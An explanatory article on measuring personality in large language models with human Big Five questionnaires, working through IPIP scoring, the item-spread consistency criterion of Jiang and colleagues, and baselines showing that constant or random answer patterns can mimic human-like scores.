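# Judging whether a language model has a personality by the consistency of its answers

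## Giving a language model a personality questionnaire and scoring it

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text from an enormous body of human writing. In recent years, researchers have given these models personality questionnaires written for people, averaged the answers, and published the averages as each model's personality. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this work, compiles the results into a profile of each model family. Alibaba's Qwen scores very high on openness and conscientiousness, and Anthropic's Claude scores high on openness and extraversion. Researchers still use these questionnaires. *FATE-5* (2026), a method for setting a model's traits to chosen levels, uses one questionnaire for training and a different one, along with dialogue tests, for testing.

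A competing view is that a model's average score on a trait proves very little. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* that the better evidence is whether a model answers all the questions about one trait in a similar way. Judging this proposal requires knowing how the questionnaires work and what people might mean when they say a model has a personality.

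### Traits and items

In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they infer it from many answers or acts. The Noba textbook module *Personality Traits* sets three conditions: people with the trait behave somewhat consistently across situations (talkative at home and at work), they stay that way over the years, and the trait distinguishes them from other people. Walking on two legs doesn't meet the third condition, because nearly everyone does it.

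Most questionnaires measure five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organized, reliable), extraversion (outgoing, talkative), agreeableness (kind, forgiving) and neuroticism (anxious, easily upset). In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert took almost 18,000 English words for describing people from a dictionary. Later researchers looked for words that tended to apply to the same people, such as "friendly" and "sociable", and found that five traits covered much of the overlap. A person's score on one trait gives little indication of their scores on the others.

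An item is one statement in the questionnaire, such as "Make friends easily". The person answering picks one of five options, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". "Make friends easily" is a positively keyed item because agreeing with it indicates more extraversion, while "Avoid crowds" is negatively keyed because agreeing with it indicates less.

Many of the items that researchers give to models come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free public collection. Its sample questionnaire scatters the items for each trait and alternates positively and negatively keyed ones, so that people have to read each statement instead of ticking the same box all the way down. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, Johnson (2014) cut a 300-item IPIP questionnaire to 120 items and chose not to balance the keys, partly because balancing them would have made the questionnaire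 less reliable. In the short version, 18 of the 24 extraversion items are positively keyed, an imbalance that matters below.

### Putting an item to a model

Jiang and colleagues used a short fixed prompt. It contains a statement in the second person ("You feel comfortable around people"), a question about how accurately the statement describes "you", and five lettered options from (A) Very Accurate to (E) Very Inaccurate, and it ends with the word "Answer:". Whatever the model writes next is its answer. The IPIP's sample instructions give people more guidance, telling them to describe themselves as they generally are now and to compare themselves with others of the same sex and roughly the same age. It isn't obvious how a model should follow those instructions.

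Some models decline to answer. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meta's LLaMA2 would not respond to certain items until the researchers added "Answer as if you were a person" to the prompt. That instruction gets the model to respond, but it also changes what the model is being asked.

Researchers then have to decide how to extract the model's answer. The simplest way is to let the model write and look for a number or letter. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with ten commercial models, and restricted 46 downloadable ones so that they could produce only a valid option. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, researchers can also score the possible answers to each item without having the model write anything. *Personality Traits in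 Large Language Models* (2023) reports results obtained this way. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, tried a variant in which they added the wording of each option to the prompt in turn, adjusted for its length, and took the most probable option.

When the model writes its answer, a setting called temperature determines how random the choice is. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on "Very Accurate" and 40% on "Moderately Accurate". At temperature 0 it picks "Very Accurate" every time. At temperature 1 it picks "Very Accurate" in about six runs out of ten and "Moderately Accurate" in the rest. Temperature 0 makes a study easy to repeat but hides how close the choice was, because a model that puts 60% on "Very Accurate" gives the same answer as one that puts 99% on it.

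Temperature settings vary a good deal between studies. Meyer and colleagues used temperature 0. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues ran each model at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Song and colleagues objected that Jiang and colleagues had sampled their answers, so a rerun would give different results, but the version of Jiang and colleagues' paper that includes Alpaca, a 2023 model, reports temperature 0. The choice of temperature can affect the scores. In one experiment that Dong and colleagues summarize, raising the temperature of the older model GPT-3 made it look more extraverted and less emotional.

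The remaining choice is whether each item opens a fresh conversation or follows the earlier items in a running one. Meyer and colleagues put every item in a fresh conversation, then repeated the test with the preceding items visible. A running conversation is closer to what people experience, since they can look back at earlier items. But a language model continues text, and if the text already holds ten answers, the eleventh may match them simply because they are there. Agreement between answers is therefore stronger evidence when the model could not see the earlier ones. Fresh conversations also make the IPIP's shuffling of items irrelevant, because the model never sees a list it could answer by repeating the same choice.

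### Scoring four items by hand

The scoring rule is the same for people and models. The IPIP scores answers to positively keyed items from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". For negatively keyed items, it replaces each answer $x$ with $6 - x$, so 5 becomes 1 and 3 stays 3. A higher score then always means more of the trait.

The IPIP adds the points up. Jiang and colleagues take their mean, which keeps the result between 1 and 5 and which is the trait score from here on. They also report the standard deviation of the same numbers, the item spread. With $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the answers after reverse scoring,

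$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - T)^2}.$$

Take four extraversion items from Johnson's questionnaire, two of each keying, and two invented answer sheets.

| Item | Key | Sheet A, raw | Sheet A, scored | Sheet B, raw | Sheet B, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make friends easily | + | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Feel comfortable around people | + | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
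| Prefer to be alone | − | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Avoid crowds | − | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Trait score | | | 4.00 | | 4.00 |
| Item spread | | | 0.71 | | 1.22 |

The scored answers on sheet A are 4, 5, 4 and 3, so the trait score is their mean, 4.00. They differ from the mean by 0, 1, 0 and −1. The squares of these differences average 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71. If the scorer had forgotten to reverse the last two items, the mean would have been 3.50 and the respondent would have seemed less sociable.

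Sheet B has the same trait score, but its answers describe someone who makes friends easily and feels uncomfortable around people. Such a person may exist, but drawing numbers from a hat could also produce 5, 2, 1 and 2, and the formula would still return 4.00. Any set of numbers from 1 to 5 has a mean between 1 and 5. If the answers to a long questionnaire are random, the mean will usually be near 3, which looks like an unremarkable person's score. The human averages that Jiang and colleagues calculated from Johnson's data range from 2.80 for neuroticism to 3.66 for agreeableness.

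The problem also occurs with real models. Jiang and colleagues report an extraversion score of 4.00 for GPT-3.5, Alpaca, and BART, an older model not trained to follow instructions. The human average is 3.41, so on trait scores alone all three models are noticeably outgoing, and equally so. But their item spreads are 1.53, 1.00 and 1.73, respectively.

BART's extraversion score is what a respondent would get by answering "Very Accurate" to every item, whatever its content. On Johnson's extraversion scale, that respondent would get 5 points on each of 18 items and 1 point on each of the 6 reverse-scored items. The total is 96 points over 24 items, which gives a trait score of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 1.73, the same figures as in BART's row. The match on one trait doesn't prove that BART answered this way, but its trait score is consistent with it. Song and colleagues had warned that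 a test-taker can pick one option blindly and still get a valid-looking mean and standard deviation. Meyer and colleagues found that five of their 56 models gave the same number to all 300 items of a Big Five questionnaire.

### What "the model has a personality" can mean

At least five different claims go under this phrase, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

1. The model's answers form a repeatable pattern. Give it the questionnaire again and much the same sheet comes back. With an unchanged prompt at temperature 0 this is close to guaranteed, and a constant answerer passes with ease.
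2. One underlying trait explains the answers. The model rates "Make friends easily" high and "Avoid crowds" low because of a single tendency, and not because of a liking for certain options, an instruction in the prompt, or familiarity with the test. Familiarity is a live possibility, since, as *FATE-5* notes, widely available items may appear in a model's training data.
3. The pattern differs from other models' patterns. If every assistant on the market described itself as equally kind and calm, kindness and calm would be to assistants roughly what walking on two legs is to people.
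4. The pattern predicts conduct. A model that scores high on agreeableness should then act agreeably when it has something else to do. Kocielnik and colleagues checked 11 models on four tasks, among them a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether the model gives in to other people's opinions. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five score and behavior, 3 reached statistical significance, about what chance alone would supply, and 2 of those ran opposite to theory. (People set a low bar here: correlations between their broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed 0.20.) A study of 25 models carries its finding in its title, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026).
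5. What the model has is the same kind of thing as human personality. Song and colleagues put emotions, self-awareness and consciousness to one side and asked only whether models display consistent patterns of behavior that someone could measure. Others worry about the items themselves. Meyer and colleagues point out that many of them presuppose a body or a will, as "I like to go to parties" does, and so may not measure anything in a language model even when the answers look orderly.

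Writers easily shift from one of these claims to another. For much of their paper, Jiang and colleagues write of "personality-like behaviors", which commits them to little more than a pattern in the answers. They then conclude that instruction-trained models do exhibit personalities. Their main evidence is that a model's answers about one trait agree with each other, which bears most directly on the claim that a single trait explains the answers. A model could give consistent answers and still be indistinguishable from its competitors, or behave in ways its answers didn't predict.

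### Two meanings of "internal consistency"

Jiang and colleagues use "internal consistency" to mean a low item spread. The spread is calculated from a single answer sheet from one respondent, like the 0.71 for sheet A. The name has caused a fair amount of confusion because psychologists already used it for something else.

In psychology, "internal consistency" usually describes a questionnaire. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Internal consistency* defines it as a requirement that the items of a scale be statistically associated with each other. To check this, a researcher needs many respondents, to see whether those who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. The result is a reliability coefficient, most often Cronbach's alpha. For Johnson's extraversion scale, alpha was 0.89 across 619,150 people.

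A high reliability coefficient and a low item spread can each occur without the other. Suppose three respondents answer two items, and their scored answers are 5 and 3, 4 and 2, and 3 and 1. The items rise and fall together perfectly, so the reliability coefficient is at its maximum, yet each respondent has an item spread of 1. Now suppose a hundred models all give the scored answer 4 to every item. Every item spread is zero, but the reliability coefficient can't be computed because the respondents don't differ from one another.

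Even specialists use "internal consistency" both for one respondent's agreement with itself and for correlations between items across respondents. Johnson reports alphas throughout but also threw out individual answer sheets for "insufficient internal consistency". Dong and colleagues' survey applies the phrase to one model's agreement with itself and, a few pages later, also lists reliability coefficients under "consistency". Jiang and colleagues find that Alpaca matches people in internal consistency, while Meyer and colleagues find that internal consistency among models falls to about zero on balanced scales, which have equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items. These findings can both be true because Jiang and colleagues compare item spreads, whereas Meyer and colleagues report correlations between items across 56 models.

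## Measuring whether answers about one trait agree

Jiang and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper in May 2022 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. In an appendix, they concede that random answers also produce a trait score, so the score can't justify saying that a model has a personality. They rely mainly on answers that agree with each other, but also on explanations that fit the answers and on short essays that human readers judged.

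1. Personality is a set of consistent behaviors. (The definition of human personality that they start from also covers thinking and feeling, which they set aside as hard to examine in a machine.)
2. Answering an item is behavior, and all the items for one trait ask about the same tendency. A respondent with a stable trait should therefore give similar answers to all of them, once the negatively keyed ones are reversed.
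3. The trait score doesn't reveal whether the answers were similar. The item spread does.
4. So the item spread is where to look for a trait.

The second step, that a trait leads to similar answers, is disputed. If it is true, widely scattered answers count against a trait. Inferring a trait from similar answers also requires assuming that nothing else made them similar. Jiang and colleagues argue against two alternatives, picking at random and picking the same letter every time. In their example, a model always answers "A", which is worth 5 on some items and 1 on others, so its scores pile up at both ends of the scale and the spread is large. Ruling out these two alternatives still leaves other possible causes of similar answers, such as an instruction in the prompt.

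### How the trait score limits the spread

The trait score $T$ and the item spread $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same scored answers, and they aren't independent. Every scored answer $y_i$ lies between 1 and 5, so $(5 - y_i)(y_i - 1)$ is never negative, and multiplying out gives $y_i^2 \le 6y_i - 5$. Averaging over the items and subtracting $T^2$ from both sides yields

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{(5 - T)(T - 1)}.$$

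A respondent with a trait score of 3 can have a spread as high as 2. The limit falls to 1.73 at a score of 4 and to 0.62 at 4.9. A model that describes itself very favorably throughout will therefore have a low spread partly because a high one isn't possible at its trait score. The raw spread isn't adjusted for this limit, so comparing two models' spreads is safest when their trait scores are close.

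Psychologists had already used nearly the same statistic to detect people who fill in questionnaires without reading them. Marjanovic, Holden and colleagues (2015), in *The inter-item standard deviation (ISD)*, compared 134 students' answers to a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 134 randomly generated sets of answers. The students' average spreads on the five traits ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, and those of the random answers from 1.35 to 1.43. (Their formula divides by the number of items minus one, rather than the number of items, which makes a spread about 4% larger on a 12-item scale.) The spread on a single trait classified 80 to 89% of the answer sets correctly, and the average of all five spreads classified nearly 96% correctly.

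In that study, a low spread meant that someone had probably read the questions. Psychologists had other grounds for believing that students have traits, so they didn't need the statistic to show it. Jiang and colleagues use the statistic for the harder task of finding out whether there is a trait at all.

### Two further conditions

A respondent that picks "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" for every item has a spread of zero, the most consistent result possible. To exclude such cases, Jiang and colleagues also require the trait score to lie away from the midpoint of 3.

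The condition removes the respondent that never commits itself, but it also removes some respondents that have a moderate amount of the trait and report it accurately. Many people are moderately extraverted, and a score near 3 is correct for them. The average human score for neuroticism in Jiang and colleagues' data is 2.80, only 0.2 points from the middle.

The criterion also requires a model's answers about one trait to vary about as much as a person's do. The average spread in people is close to 1.0 on all five traits, so a person's answers typically fall about one step on the scale from that person's own mean. People evidently don't describe themselves very uniformly, so the criterion doesn't require a model to be very uniform.

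It isn't entirely clear whether this condition requires a spread close to people's or just a low one. If the aim is to match people, a spread of 0.4 fails just as 1.6 does. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Jiang and colleagues treat a lower spread as more stable, as when they prompt GPT-3.5 to adopt a given personality and its spreads mostly shrink. By that standard, a model would do very well on a test meant to measure likeness to people if it answered far more uniformly than any person.

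### Where the human figures come from

The benchmark comes from the answers of 619,150 people who filled in Johnson's 120-item questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO-120, on a website to get feedback about their personality. Their average age was 25.2, and about 60% were women. Kajonius and Johnson (2019) put the answers and the scoring key in a public archive as *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"*, so anyone can redo the calculation.

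Johnson started with 690,863 answer sheets and removed about one in ten because they were duplicates, had too many gaps, looked inattentive, or were too inconsistent. This screening makes sense for studying personality, but it means the human benchmark for consistency comes from people who had already passed a consistency check. The full group of people who took the questionnaire would presumably be somewhat less consistent on average. No one screened the models this way, so the comparison slightly favors the humans.

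A bigger weakness is comparing models with a single human average, because people differ in how consistently they answer. Among the students whom Marjanovic and colleagues tested, the spread of a person's answers on a given trait had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 across students, so spreads from about 0.6 to 1.2 were ordinary. A model with a spread of 1.2 is further from the average than one with a spread of 1.0, but it may be no less like a person. A human range would have been a better benchmark, and the archived answers are enough to calculate one.

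### The Machine Personality Inventory and six models

Jiang and colleagues' questionnaire, the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), uses existing items written for people, rephrased so that each begins with "You". The shorter form has Johnson's 120 items, 24 for each trait, and the longer one has about 1,000.

Jiang and colleagues gave both forms to six models at temperature 0. GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX had been trained only to continue text. BART had further training in judging whether one sentence follows from another. T0++ had been trained on many language tasks phrased as instructions, and Alpaca on 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable responses. GPT-3.5, by far the largest, had also been trained on human ratings of its answers. All six are long obsolete, and their scores are of little use for judging current assistants. The models matter here because Jiang and colleagues tried out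 the criterion on them.

Each cell below gives the trait score on the 120-item form, with the item spread in brackets. The last two rows average the five spreads for each form.

| Trait | BART | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-NeoX 20B | T0++ 11B | Alpaca 7B | GPT-3.5 175B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.00 (2.00) | 4.04 (1.49) | 2.71 (1.24) | 4.00 (0.95) | 3.58 (1.08) | 3.50 (1.76) | 3.44 (1.06) |
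| Conscientiousness | 2.83 (1.99) | 2.46 (1.41) | 3.09 (1.56) | 4.33 (0.47) | 3.75 (0.97) | 3.83 (1.52) | 3.60 (0.99) |
| Extraversion | 4.00 (1.73) | 3.58 (1.41) | 3.29 (1.14) | 3.83 (1.05) | 4.00 (1.00) | 4.00 (1.53) | 3.41 (1.03) |
| Agreeableness | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.33 (1.46) | 2.92 (1.27) | 4.39 (1.01) | 3.50 (0.87) | 3.58 (1.22) | 3.66 (1.02) |
| Neuroticism | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.00 (1.58) | 3.25 (1.45) | 1.57 (0.73) | 2.75 (0.88) | 3.12 (1.69) | 2.80 (1.03) |
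| Mean spread, 120 items | 1.87 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| Mean spread, 1,000 items | 1.97 | 1.57 | 1.38 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.53 | – |

Alpaca is the best case for the criterion. Its spread is within 0.15 of the human average on every trait, and its mean spread hardly changes on the longer questionnaire. T0++ also looks consistent, but its spread on conscientiousness rises from 0.47 to 1.03 on the longer questionnaire. The very low figure therefore depended a lot on which 24 items were in the short form. T0++'s scores are also flattering, with high agreeableness and conscientiousness and very low neuroticism, and scores like these hold down the spread.

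On all five traits, BART's answers have the largest spread possible for its score, which can happen only if every scored answer was a 1 or a 5. GPT-NeoX's five trait scores on the 1,000-item form all fall between 2.98 and 3.05, and it fails the midpoint condition on every trait. It had appeared slightly low in openness on the 120-item form, but this disappeared on the longer one.

### What Jiang and colleagues concluded

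Jiang and colleagues conclude that models with this kind of further training, which they call aligned models, do exhibit personality. They think the training matters for personality to emerge, citing GPT-3.5 and Alpaca. The survey by Dong and colleagues repeats this result in similar terms, reporting that both models reach near-human stability.

The table supports this for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's spread is at least half a point above the human average on four of the five traits. It is also above that of GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with no such training, on four of the five traits. GPT-3.5's mean spread of 1.54 is higher than the average of the randomly generated sheets in the student study. That study used a different questionnaire, but a person whose answers were this scattered would clearly have been suspected of not reading it.

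GPT-3.5 does score close to people on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, within a quarter of a point of the human mean on each. But the argument from consistency was meant to replace this kind of evidence. By Jiang and colleagues' own criterion, one of the two models they single out is a fairly good example. T0++ would be a second, but it wasn't trained on human ratings and isn't usually what people mean by an aligned model.

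The models are also harder to compare than they appear in the table, because they didn't all get the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues wrote a template for each model to get it to respond well. GPT-Neo's template ends partway through a sentence in which the model is choosing the best description of itself. T0++ got numbers running from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate", while the others got letters starting with "Very Accurate". A model that tends to pick the first option would give opposite answers in the two formats. Some of the difference in spread between two models may therefore come from their templates. The six models also differ in size and design, so the table can't isolate the effect of training.

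Jiang and colleagues warn that their result does not show that language models are human or conscious. They add that the models learned mostly from English text, which may skew the answers towards the outlook of Western, educated and relatively rich populations.

### Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its answers

Jiang and colleagues also worried that a model might answer with valid letters without understanding the statements. To check, they changed the prompt so that GPT-3.5 had to choose an option and explain why. They print five examples, one per trait, and report that the explanations are consistent with the choices.

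GPT-3.5 rated the statement "You love large parties" as "Moderately Accurate" and explained that it enjoys such parties but doesn't necessarily love them. It gave the same rating to "You tend to be lazy", explaining that it is lazy at times and productive at others. Both explanations address the statement and fit an answer one step below the top of the scale. This is decent evidence that GPT-3.5 could interpret the items, and it counts against the idea that the letters it chose were unrelated to the statements.

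The agreement between GPT-3.5's choice and its explanation is weak evidence of a trait. GPT-3.5 had never been to a party, so its explanation can't be a report of what it enjoys. The choice also comes before the explanation in the printed examples, and once the text contains "Moderately Accurate", a justification of that answer is the natural continuation, whatever led to the choice. A better test would be to insert the opposite answer and see whether the model defends it just as fluently.

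One of the five examples doesn't fit very well either. GPT-3.5 rated "You dislike yourself" as moderately accurate, then explained that it doesn't completely dislike itself, has moments of self-doubt, and recognizes its strengths and weaknesses. A person could write the same thing after choosing "Moderately Inaccurate", so the explanation does little to show why the model gave the answer it did.

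The check also covers one item at a time, while the criterion concerns agreement across items. A model could explain each of 24 answers sensibly and still contradict itself from one to the next, and GPT-3.5's high spreads suggest that it often did. The check shows that GPT-3.5 understood the questions, but it involved no other model and can't support Dong and colleagues' claim that the explanations "further validated" the models' stability.

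### Later uses of the criterion

Other researchers have reused the questionnaire and the statistic. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ways to push a model towards or away from a trait, still uses the 120-item MPI with a prompt that closely follows the original. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) measures internal consistency by the standard deviation of a model's answers to a trait's items, and treats this as an indication of how stable the model's personality is.

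One result in the second of these shows why Jiang and colleagues wanted the midpoint condition. On a different Big Five questionnaire, ChatGPT had an extraversion score of 3.00 with a spread of 0.00, so it must have given the middle answer to every extraversion item. Judged by spread alone, this is the most stable trait measured in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Chinese model GLM4, and GPT-4's openness, with a score of 3.40 and a spread of 1.50, is the least stable. But ChatGPT's answers don't show whether it is outgoing, because a refusal to take sides would explain them as well as a middling level of extraversion would.

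As of 2026, researchers have not settled whether consistent answers are good evidence that a language model has a personality. Meyer and colleagues attribute much of the apparent consistency to response bias.

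## What fixed and random answer patterns score

The most extreme response bias is to give the same answer to every item. *MPI*, an early version of a paper by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), argues that the results of such a respondent would "unavoidably" have high variance, which would rule out a stable personality. Its example is a model that always answers "B", which means "Moderately Accurate" in most of the paper's prompts. The argument fails for "B", but it holds for "A", or "Very Accurate", which the appendix to the final version uses instead.

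### The arithmetic of a constant answerer

Let $c$ be the answer the respondent always gives, from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate", and let $p$ be the share of positively keyed items. Reverse scoring leaves the positively keyed items at $c$ and turns the others into $6 - c$. The trait score is therefore

$$T = pc + (1-p)(6-c) = 3 + (2p-1)(c-3).$$

The scored answers take only two values, which lie $2|c-3|$ apart. When numbers take two values in shares $p$ and $1-p$, their standard deviation is the distance between the values times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the item spread is

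$$\sigma = 2|c-3|\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Johnson's openness scale has 24 items, 12 keyed positively and 12 negatively, so $p$ is 0.5. A respondent that always answers "Very Accurate" gets twelve 5s and twelve 1s. The mean is 3.00, and every scored answer is 2 points from it, so the spread is 2.00. This is the largest spread possible on a five-point scale, so Jiang and colleagues are right about this respondent.

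A respondent that always answers "Moderately Accurate" gets twelve 4s and twelve 2s. The mean is 3.00 again, but every scored answer is only 1 point away from it, so the spread is 1.00, compared with 1.06 for the average person on openness. A respondent that ignores the items can therefore match people on the statistic that Jiang and colleagues use to detect a personality.

A respondent that always answers "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" has a spread of zero, because reverse scoring leaves a 3 unchanged. If all the items are keyed the same way, $p$ is 0 or 1 and the square root is zero, so every respondent that always gives the same answer has a spread of zero.

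If a respondent answers at random, picking each of the five options equally often, reverse scoring makes no difference on average. The squared distances from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the spread is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Individual sheets of 24 random answers vary, but about 19 in 20 have a spread between 1.1 and 1.6 and a trait score between 2.4 and 3.6.

A respondent that picks at random among only the middle three options on the scale has a spread of about 0.82, lower than the average person's.

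The table gives the trait score for each pattern, with the spread in brackets. The first two scales are from Johnson's questionnaire, and the last has only positively keyed items.

| Answer pattern | Openness (12 of 24 positive) | Extraversion (18 of 24 positive) | All items positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Very Accurate" | 3.00 (2.00) | 4.00 (1.73) | 5.00 (0.00) |
| Always "Moderately Accurate" | 3.00 (1.00) | 3.50 (0.87) | 4.00 (0.00) |
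| Always "Neither" | 3.00 (0.00) | 3.00 (0.00) | 3.00 (0.00) |
| Always "Moderately Inaccurate" | 3.00 (1.00) | 2.50 (0.87) | 2.00 (0.00) |
| Always "Very Inaccurate" | 3.00 (2.00) | 2.00 (1.73) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Random, all five options | 3.00 (1.41) | 3.00 (1.41) | 3.00 (1.41) |
| Random, middle three options | 3.00 (0.82) | 3.00 (0.82) | 3.00 (0.82) |
| Average person | 3.44 (1.06) | 3.41 (1.03) | – |

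### Which constant answerers pass

Respondents that give the same answer to every item have a trait score of exactly 3.00 on the openness scale. They therefore all fail Jiang and colleagues' midpoint condition, including the one that always answers "Moderately Accurate", which would have passed on spread alone.

This protection disappears when the keys are unbalanced. On Johnson's extraversion scale, always answering "Moderately Accurate" gives a trait score of 3.50 and a spread of 0.87. The score is above the midpoint and within a tenth of a point of the average person's, and the spread is slightly lower than average. A researcher who saw only these two numbers would probably conclude that the respondent was mildly but quite consistently outgoing.

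The result is even worse when all of a scale's items are keyed in the same direction, because always choosing the same option, unless it is the middle one, looks like evidence of a perfectly stable trait.

Scales whose items are all keyed in the same direction are common. Johnson's questionnaire divides each of the five traits into six facets with four items each, and in Johnson's published key, 9 of the 30 facets are keyed in only one direction. All four cheerfulness items are positively keyed ("Radiate joy", "Love life"), and all four cooperation items are negatively keyed ("Insult people", "Get back at others"). A respondent that answers "Very Accurate" to everything would therefore appear very cheerful and very quarrelsome, scoring 5.00 for cheerfulness and 1.00 for cooperation with no spread on either. Jiang and colleagues calculated the spread over all 24 items of a trait, which avoids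 the problem, but anyone who applied their criterion to single facets would encounter it.

### BART's answers

Jiang and colleagues don't compare their results with these baselines. Doing so requires only the two formulas, their table of results and the number of positively keyed items for each trait. Johnson's item list has 12 such items for openness, 11 for conscientiousness, 18 for extraversion, 7 for agreeableness and 17 for neuroticism. These add up to 65, which matches Johnson's total for the whole questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues' released code uses the scoring rule assumed here, which gives "A" 5 points on a positively keyed item and 1 on a negatively keyed one.

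| Trait | Positive items, of 24 | Always "Very Accurate" | BART | Always "Moderately Accurate" | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 12 | 3.00 (2.00) | 3.00 (2.00) | 3.00 (1.00) | 3.58 (1.08) |
| Conscientiousness | 11 | 2.83 (1.99) | 2.83 (1.99) | 2.92 (1.00) | 3.75 (0.97) |
| Extraversion | 18 | 4.00 (1.73) | 4.00 (1.73) | 3.50 (0.87) | 4.00 (1.00) |
| Agreeableness | 7 | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.58 (0.91) | 3.50 (0.87) |
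| Neuroticism | 17 | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.42 (0.91) | 2.75 (0.88) |

All ten of BART's figures match the "Very Accurate" pattern to two decimal places. Coincidence might explain the match on extraversion alone, but it's very hard to explain all five traits that way. BART's scored answers were all 1s and 5s. If it didn't always answer "Very Accurate", it must have answered "Very Inaccurate" to equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items within each trait, so that the effects cancelled out.

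BART's results on the 1,000-item form show the same pattern. Its trait scores range from 2.92 to 3.62, and each spread is again the largest possible for its score. If BART gave one answer throughout, between 48% and 66% of the items for each trait must be positively keyed. Readers can check this against the key file in the released code.

BART apparently rated "Very Accurate" highest for every item. The way Jiang and colleagues tested it may have contributed, because they used it as a classifier that rated how well each option fitted the prompt instead of having it write an answer. We can't tell from the scores whether the option's wording, its letter "A" or its position at the top of the list was responsible.

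BART fails the criterion, as it should, but it was the most predictable respondent in the study. It gave 120 identical answers, and its large spread came entirely from reverse scoring, which turned them into a mixture of 1s and 5s. A high spread is easily read as erratic behavior, and Jiang and colleagues wrote in the early version that the smaller models "fail to exhibit stable personality". Also reporting the standard deviation of the raw answers would have made BART's consistency obvious, because it would have been zero on every trait.

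### Alpaca and T0++

Alpaca is the best case for the criterion because its spreads are close to the average person's. They are also within 0.14 of the spreads from always answering "Moderately Accurate", so they fit a constant answerer about as well as they fit a person.

Alpaca's trait scores show that it didn't give the same answer to every item. Most extraversion items are positively keyed and most agreeableness items are negatively keyed, so a tendency to agree raises extraversion and lowers agreeableness. A respondent that always gives the same answer therefore can't score above 3 on both. Alpaca scored 4.00 on extraversion and 3.50 on agreeableness, so its answers must have depended on the items to some extent, though it may still have had a partial preference for one option.

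The same reasoning rules out a fixed answer pattern for T0++, which scores 3.83 for extraversion and 4.39 for agreeableness. Both models' spreads also lie below the usual range for uniformly random answers on every trait. The baselines are therefore consistent with Jiang and colleagues' reading of these two models, but much of the support comes from the trait scores and the scoring key. Jiang and colleagues set the average score aside as weak evidence. It is weak for a single trait, but scores from several scales with different keying are more informative together.

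### GPT-3.5 and the random value

GPT-3.5's spread is above 1.41, the value for uniformly random answers, on every trait except agreeableness, where it is 1.22. On the 1,000-item form, where chance matters less, the spreads for the same four traits are again above 1.41, and agreeableness is just below at 1.40. This is a further reason to doubt Jiang and colleagues' claim that GPT-3.5 reached human-level consistency.

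A spread can exceed the random value only if the respondent chooses the ends of the scale more often than a random picker would, so a higher spread doesn't mean more random answers. GPT-3.5's spreads for openness and neuroticism lie outside the range that 24 random answers usually produce, so it was probably giving emphatic answers that pointed in opposite directions on the same trait. It didn't give the same answer to every item, since it scored above 3 on both extraversion and agreeableness.

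The claim of human-level consistency seems to have come from the early version of the paper, which tested an older model, GPT-3, and made the claim about GPT-3 and T0++. One column in its table is labelled σ, but the figures are evidently variances. BART's openness figure is 4.00, which is impossible for a standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5, and the square roots of the figures for BART, T0++ and people match the later table. GPT-3's standard deviations are therefore 1.04, 0.57, 1.11, 1.14 and 0.88, which are close to the human figures or below them. The final version replaced GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and drew a similar conclusion, although GPT-3.5's standard deviations were much larger.

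Of the models, GPT-NeoX looks most like a random answerer. On the 120-item form, all five of its trait scores and their spreads fall within the usual range for random answers. On the 1,000-item form, its trait scores are all very close to 3 and its spreads run from 1.34 to 1.41. Its answers seem to have had little to do with which end of the trait an item described, though they weren't random, since the temperature was 0.

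### Models that choose the middle option

*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for nine models on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. It is another version of the benchmark in which ChatGPT gave the middle answer to every extraversion item. Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b both have a trait score of 3.00 and a spread of 0.00 on extraversion and neuroticism. The benchmark doesn't include the individual answers, but every scored answer on those two traits must have been a 3. Reverse-scoring leaves a 3 unchanged, so the models' original answers must also have been 3.

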